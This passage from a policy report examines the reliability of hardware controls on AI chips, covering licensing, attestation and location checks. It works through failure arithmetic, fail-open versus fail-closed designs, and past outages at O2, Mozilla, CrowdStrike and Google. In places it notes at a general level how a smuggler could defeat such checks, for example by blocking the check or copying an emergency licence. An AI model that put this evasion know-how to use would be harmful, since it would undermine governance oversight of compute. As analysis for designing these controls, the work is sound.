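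O'Gara and colleagues suggest layers of defence, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. They also suggest running the controls on as few well-protected components as possible, because each extra component gives an attacker something else to attack. These two suggestions conflict. Layers also have a drawback for honest owners, because if a chip runs only when every check succeeds, its owner needs every layer to work for the chip's whole life.

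### What one chip would depend on

Suppose that a chip in Malaysia runs only with approved firmware, a fresh attestation, a recent location check and a current licence. At least 16 things then have to work:

| Check | What has to work | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Root of trust, signature check, stored public key, record of the oldest permitted version | Chip maker |
| Attestation | Device key, certificate chain, verifier's server, list of approved fingerprints | Chip maker and verifier |
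| Location | Landmark server, its clock, its signing key, a fast network route | Server operator and internet provider |
| Licence | Issuer's signing keys, usage meter, memory that records used licences, a way to deliver new ones | Licensing office and data centre |

Some failures happen even when every part works. Suppose the chip maker releases a security fix and the data centre installs it the same day, but the verifier has not yet added the new firmware's fingerprint to its list of approved versions. The chips fail attestation, the licensing office refuses to renew their licences, and the chips stop working a few days later. A system with sixteen parts has 120 pairs of parts, and engineers are unlikely to test every pair in every state.

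### Flaws in security hardware

Ansari describes the history of Intel's trusted execution environment, SGX, as cautionary. Two attacks on it, Foreshadow in 2018 and SGAxe in 2020, let researchers extract the keys that Intel processors used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could have passed off an ordinary program as a protected one. Ansari also cites tests that found design flaws and crashes in systems built on TrustZone, a similar feature of Arm processors. A crash in the part of a chip that approves licences could stop an honest owner's work.

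In 2025 Google researchers showed that many AMD processors would accept microcode (the lowest level of a processor's instructions) that AMD had not signed. As a demonstration, they made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. If a licensing system took its nonces from an instruction that failed this way, an owner could keep reusing one licence. Petrie's security blocks generate their own random numbers, which protects them from this particular failure.

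Management firmware has had serious flaws too. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed one in MegaRAC, which several server makers use in their management controllers. An attacker who could reach a controller over the network could take it over without a password, then install malicious software or permanently damage the server. By June attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. If a data centre delivered licences through such a controller, an intruder could block them, though not forge them.

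Fixing a flaw can also interrupt service. When Intel fixes a serious flaw in SGX, its attestation service starts reporting unpatched computers as out of date, and a strict verifier will reject computers it accepted the day before.

### The arithmetic of required services

Availability is the share of time that a service works. If a chip needs several independent services at once, its availability is their individual availabilities multiplied together. For five services that each work 99.9% of the time:

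0.999^5 ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%

That is about 44 hours of downtime a year, compared with nine for a single service. Better services help more than fewer ones:

| Services required | Yearly downtime if each works 99.9% of the time | Yearly downtime if each works 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 | 87 hours | 8.8 hours |

If all five services ran on the same cloud, many of their outages would coincide and the total downtime would be below 44 hours. Shared weaknesses also make backups less effective. If either of two landmark servers is sufficient, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. If one failure in 20 disabled both, that would rise to about 26 minutes.

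These sums apply to a chip that needs every service all the time, which is a design choice. The licensing office could instead check attestation and location only when a licence is renewed. Between renewals, the chip would check only the licence it already holds. An owner who renewed two days early would not notice a nine-hour outage, or even five of them in a year, because only an outage longer than those two days would stop the chip.

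Chips can also make mistakes of their own, for example when a memory error makes a valid licence look invalid. A large training run usually stops if one of its chips stops, so rare mistakes add up. With 10,000 chips and a one-in-100,000 chance per chip per day of a false refusal, the expected number is

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days

A 90-day run would therefore stop about nine times. If each stop idled the whole cluster for half an hour while engineers replaced the chip and reloaded the last checkpoint, the run would lose 45,000 of its 21.6 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, 10,000 GPUs would have about 17 ordinary faults every ten days, so one false refusal in that time would add only about 6% to that number.

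Petrie's security blocks need to be much more reliable. Their large number makes an attack harder, but it also means that an honest owner needs nearly all of them to approve their licences. Ten thousand chips with 1,000 blocks each have ten million blocks. If one mistaken refusal were enough to stop the run, keeping stops an average of ten days apart would require each block to fail no more than once in 100 million days, or once in 200 million renewals at two licences a day. Ansari also thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. Larger blocks would still take up little of the chip, but engineers would have more circuitry to verify.

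### Fail-closed and fail-open

A fail-closed chip stops when it cannot complete a check, so a fault in the checking system shuts down honest owners' chips. A fail-open chip keeps running, so a dishonest owner can escape the check by preventing it from completing, perhaps just by unplugging a network cable.

Web browsers show the weakness of fail-open checks. Some ask a server whether a website's certificate is still valid, but load the page anyway if they get no answer. An attacker who has stolen the certificate and controls the victim's network can block the answer, and the browser will then accept the certificate even if it has been revoked.

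O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood landmark servers with traffic until they stopped responding. If chips had to pass a location check to keep running, a hostile state could use this attack to shut down data centres across a region. If chips kept running when the check couldn't be completed, a smuggler could use the same attack to avoid it.

Google's cloud services suffered an outage on 12 June 2025 that began in Service Control, a program that checks customers' requests against policies such as usage limits. Google had added new code to the program one region at a time, but ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* explains that the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. According to Google's incident report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields then spread worldwide within seconds, and the program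 crashed repeatedly in every region. Google promised to rebuild Service Control to fail open, so that requests would still go through if a check failed, according to a copy of the report on a status page run by Ventrata, a Google customer. This is sensible for usage limits, because briefly exceeding one does little harm. It would be a poor rule for a chip lock, because the people the lock is mainly meant to stop would deliberately make the check fail.

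A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance, and notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But this protects the wrong customers, because the owner of 10,000 chips would keep the performance of 100, while a hospital with eight would keep less than a tenth of one chip's performance.

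A licence could be the only mechanism able to stop the chip, while location checks, power readings and inspections provided evidence. A fault in one of these other mechanisms would then prompt an investigation without stopping the chip. Suppose that four independent sources of evidence each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month and an 80% chance of catching a real violation. An investigator who acted on any single alarm would have a 3.9% chance of a false alarm and a 99.8% chance of catching the violation. Waiting for two alarms would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.06% and the chance of catching the violation to 97%.

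### Outages from certificates and updates

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. The software failed, which disrupted service for all of O2's 25 million direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network. The outage lasted almost 23 hours. It also affected SoftBank's customers in Japan and some British hospital trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage*.

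Ericsson had written the certificate permanently into the software, and nobody had told O2. Ofcom found that O2 had broken no rules and could not feasibly have done more beforehand. A data centre would be in a similar position if a chip maker hid an expiry date in closed firmware. Releasing that firmware in stages would not help, because every chip would reach the expiry date at the same time.

Five months later, a certificate expired at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox blocks add-ons that lack a valid signature, and nearly all of more than 15,000 add-ons depended on that one certificate. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the recovery. Each browser checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times, so engineers could suspend the check before every browser had run it. They also needed a new certificate, and one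 of them had to drive to the secure location where the root key needed to sign it was kept offline. Mozilla began sending out a fix in less than nine hours, and the fix took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. Some users permanently lost data that their add-ons had stored.

Mozilla knew the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) attributes the outage mainly to conflicting assumptions. The team that signed add-ons believed that Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. The team that wrote the checking code knew that Firefox ignored some dates, but may not have realised that it still enforced others. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the test plan did not cover expiry. Such a misunderstanding would be even easier to make with six separate parties looking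 after one chip's checks, as in the Malaysian example.

The largest of these failures began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent customers of its security product a file of rules for detecting attacks. One rule used a 21st piece of data, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages.

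Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports that the fix was to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online after ten days.

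CrowdStrike's file, like Google's policy change, contained data rather than new program code. Makers of chip controls would therefore need to test licences, lists of approved fingerprints and rule updates as carefully as firmware. A signature shows who sent a file, but not whether the chip can read it safely. A locked chip should still be able to load a new licence or corrected firmware, or its owner might have no way to repair it.

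### Remedies and their costs

A grace period lets a chip run for a while after a failed check. A two-day period would outlast a failure as long as O2's, provided that the fault was at the licensing office and not in the chip. But it would also give extra time to an owner whose licence the issuer has refused to renew. At the speed assumed in the licence example, 10,000 chips would complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a seven-day grace period, which is 2.4% of the 2023 reporting threshold, and 100,000 chips would reach 24%. The chip would also have to store how much of the grace period it had used, or an owner could restart it to get another one.

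If licences expire on staggered dates, a fault in the renewal system shows up while most chips are still running. With 10,000 chips on 30-day licences, for example, about 333 licences would expire each day. This helps a cloud company with many small customers, but does little for one large training run, which would stop when the first 333 licences expired unless the owner had that many spare chips.

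CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of computers first, watches for problems, and then releases them to larger groups. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them. If updates to a million chips were staged this way, with a first group of 1%, a bad update would stop 10,000 chips instead of all of them. But staged release delays security fixes, and an attacker can study the first group's update to find the flaw it repairs. Smugglers would want to be in the last group to get the fix. Attestation servers would have to accept the old and new firmware at the same time.

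Some faults appear only on a particular date, so Saint-Andre and Miller recommend testing with computers whose clocks are set ahead. This takes little effort and might have caught both expired certificates. A tamper-proof clock on a chip couldn't be set ahead this way, so the manufacturer would need special test chips and would have to make sure that none reached customers.

Licences could also arrive by courier if the network failed. Even in the embedded design, the data for ten million blocks would fit on a cheap memory stick, with about 160 megabytes of nonces and 640 megabytes of signatures. The licences would have to last longer than the courier's round trip, and after a power cut the chips would be idle until the courier came back. Removable drives can also carry malware into isolated buildings, so the data centre would need a separate computer to inspect the files.

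### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists, while "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
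| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' records, basic workload classification, coarse power monitoring, trade-data analysis, inspections, refusal of cloud customers, export controls, licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Identity checks on customers, location checks by software, chip registries, attestation using existing commercial features, limits on cluster size outside the chip, wider controls on chip-making equipment |
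| Requires R&D | FLOP meters on chips, workload attestation, proof of training, flexHEG, attestation that resists a state, off-switches, remote disablement, licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, communication limits built into chips |

None of the deployable mechanisms changes how a chip works. Ansari expects the most important mechanisms that are still missing to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for enough new chips to reach data centres. He worries that by then chip-making may have spread to more countries, leaving the few governments that could now require such features with less influence.

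The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, not based on a survey of experts or independent tests. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. Some ratings are already out of date, since Liu and Sharma had a working prototype for recording and re-running training by September, and NVIDIA made its location software compulsory for some customers in November. He also rated each mechanism separately, so several near-term mechanisms combined might take longer to make reliable than any one of them.

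### How much of the complexity is new

Large data centres already manage much of this complexity. The H100 supports signed firmware and attestation, and Ansari notes that it counts its own operations and memory use. A basic licensing system could reuse these features and add a licence check, a protected meter and a way to deliver licences. Operators already renew certificates, install firmware updates and replace faulty GPUs every day. This is good evidence against the claim that any chip control would add an unmanageable amount of new code, especially for mechanisms that only report. If NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence broke down, auditors would lose some readings but the GPUs would keep working.

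The reply is weaker for mechanisms that can stop a chip, because the owner of a licensed chip could not turn them off. A lock that the owner could suspend would not restrain a smuggler. By contrast, Mozilla suspended its own check within hours, Google's new code came with an emergency off switch, and CrowdStrike's customers could delete the faulty file themselves. Existing attestation is also usually optional, and a data centre that uses it can relax its own rules when something goes wrong.

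The licence issuer would therefore hold the power to suspend the lock. It might have to do this at night for chips around the world, while its signing keys were in safes in several countries. To save time, the key holders could sign an emergency licence in advance that let every chip run for seven days, but a thief who copied it could run every smuggled chip for a week. Because nobody could know the chips' nonces in advance, the chips would also need a separate rule for accepting this licence and a permanent record of its use, and engineers would have to test both.
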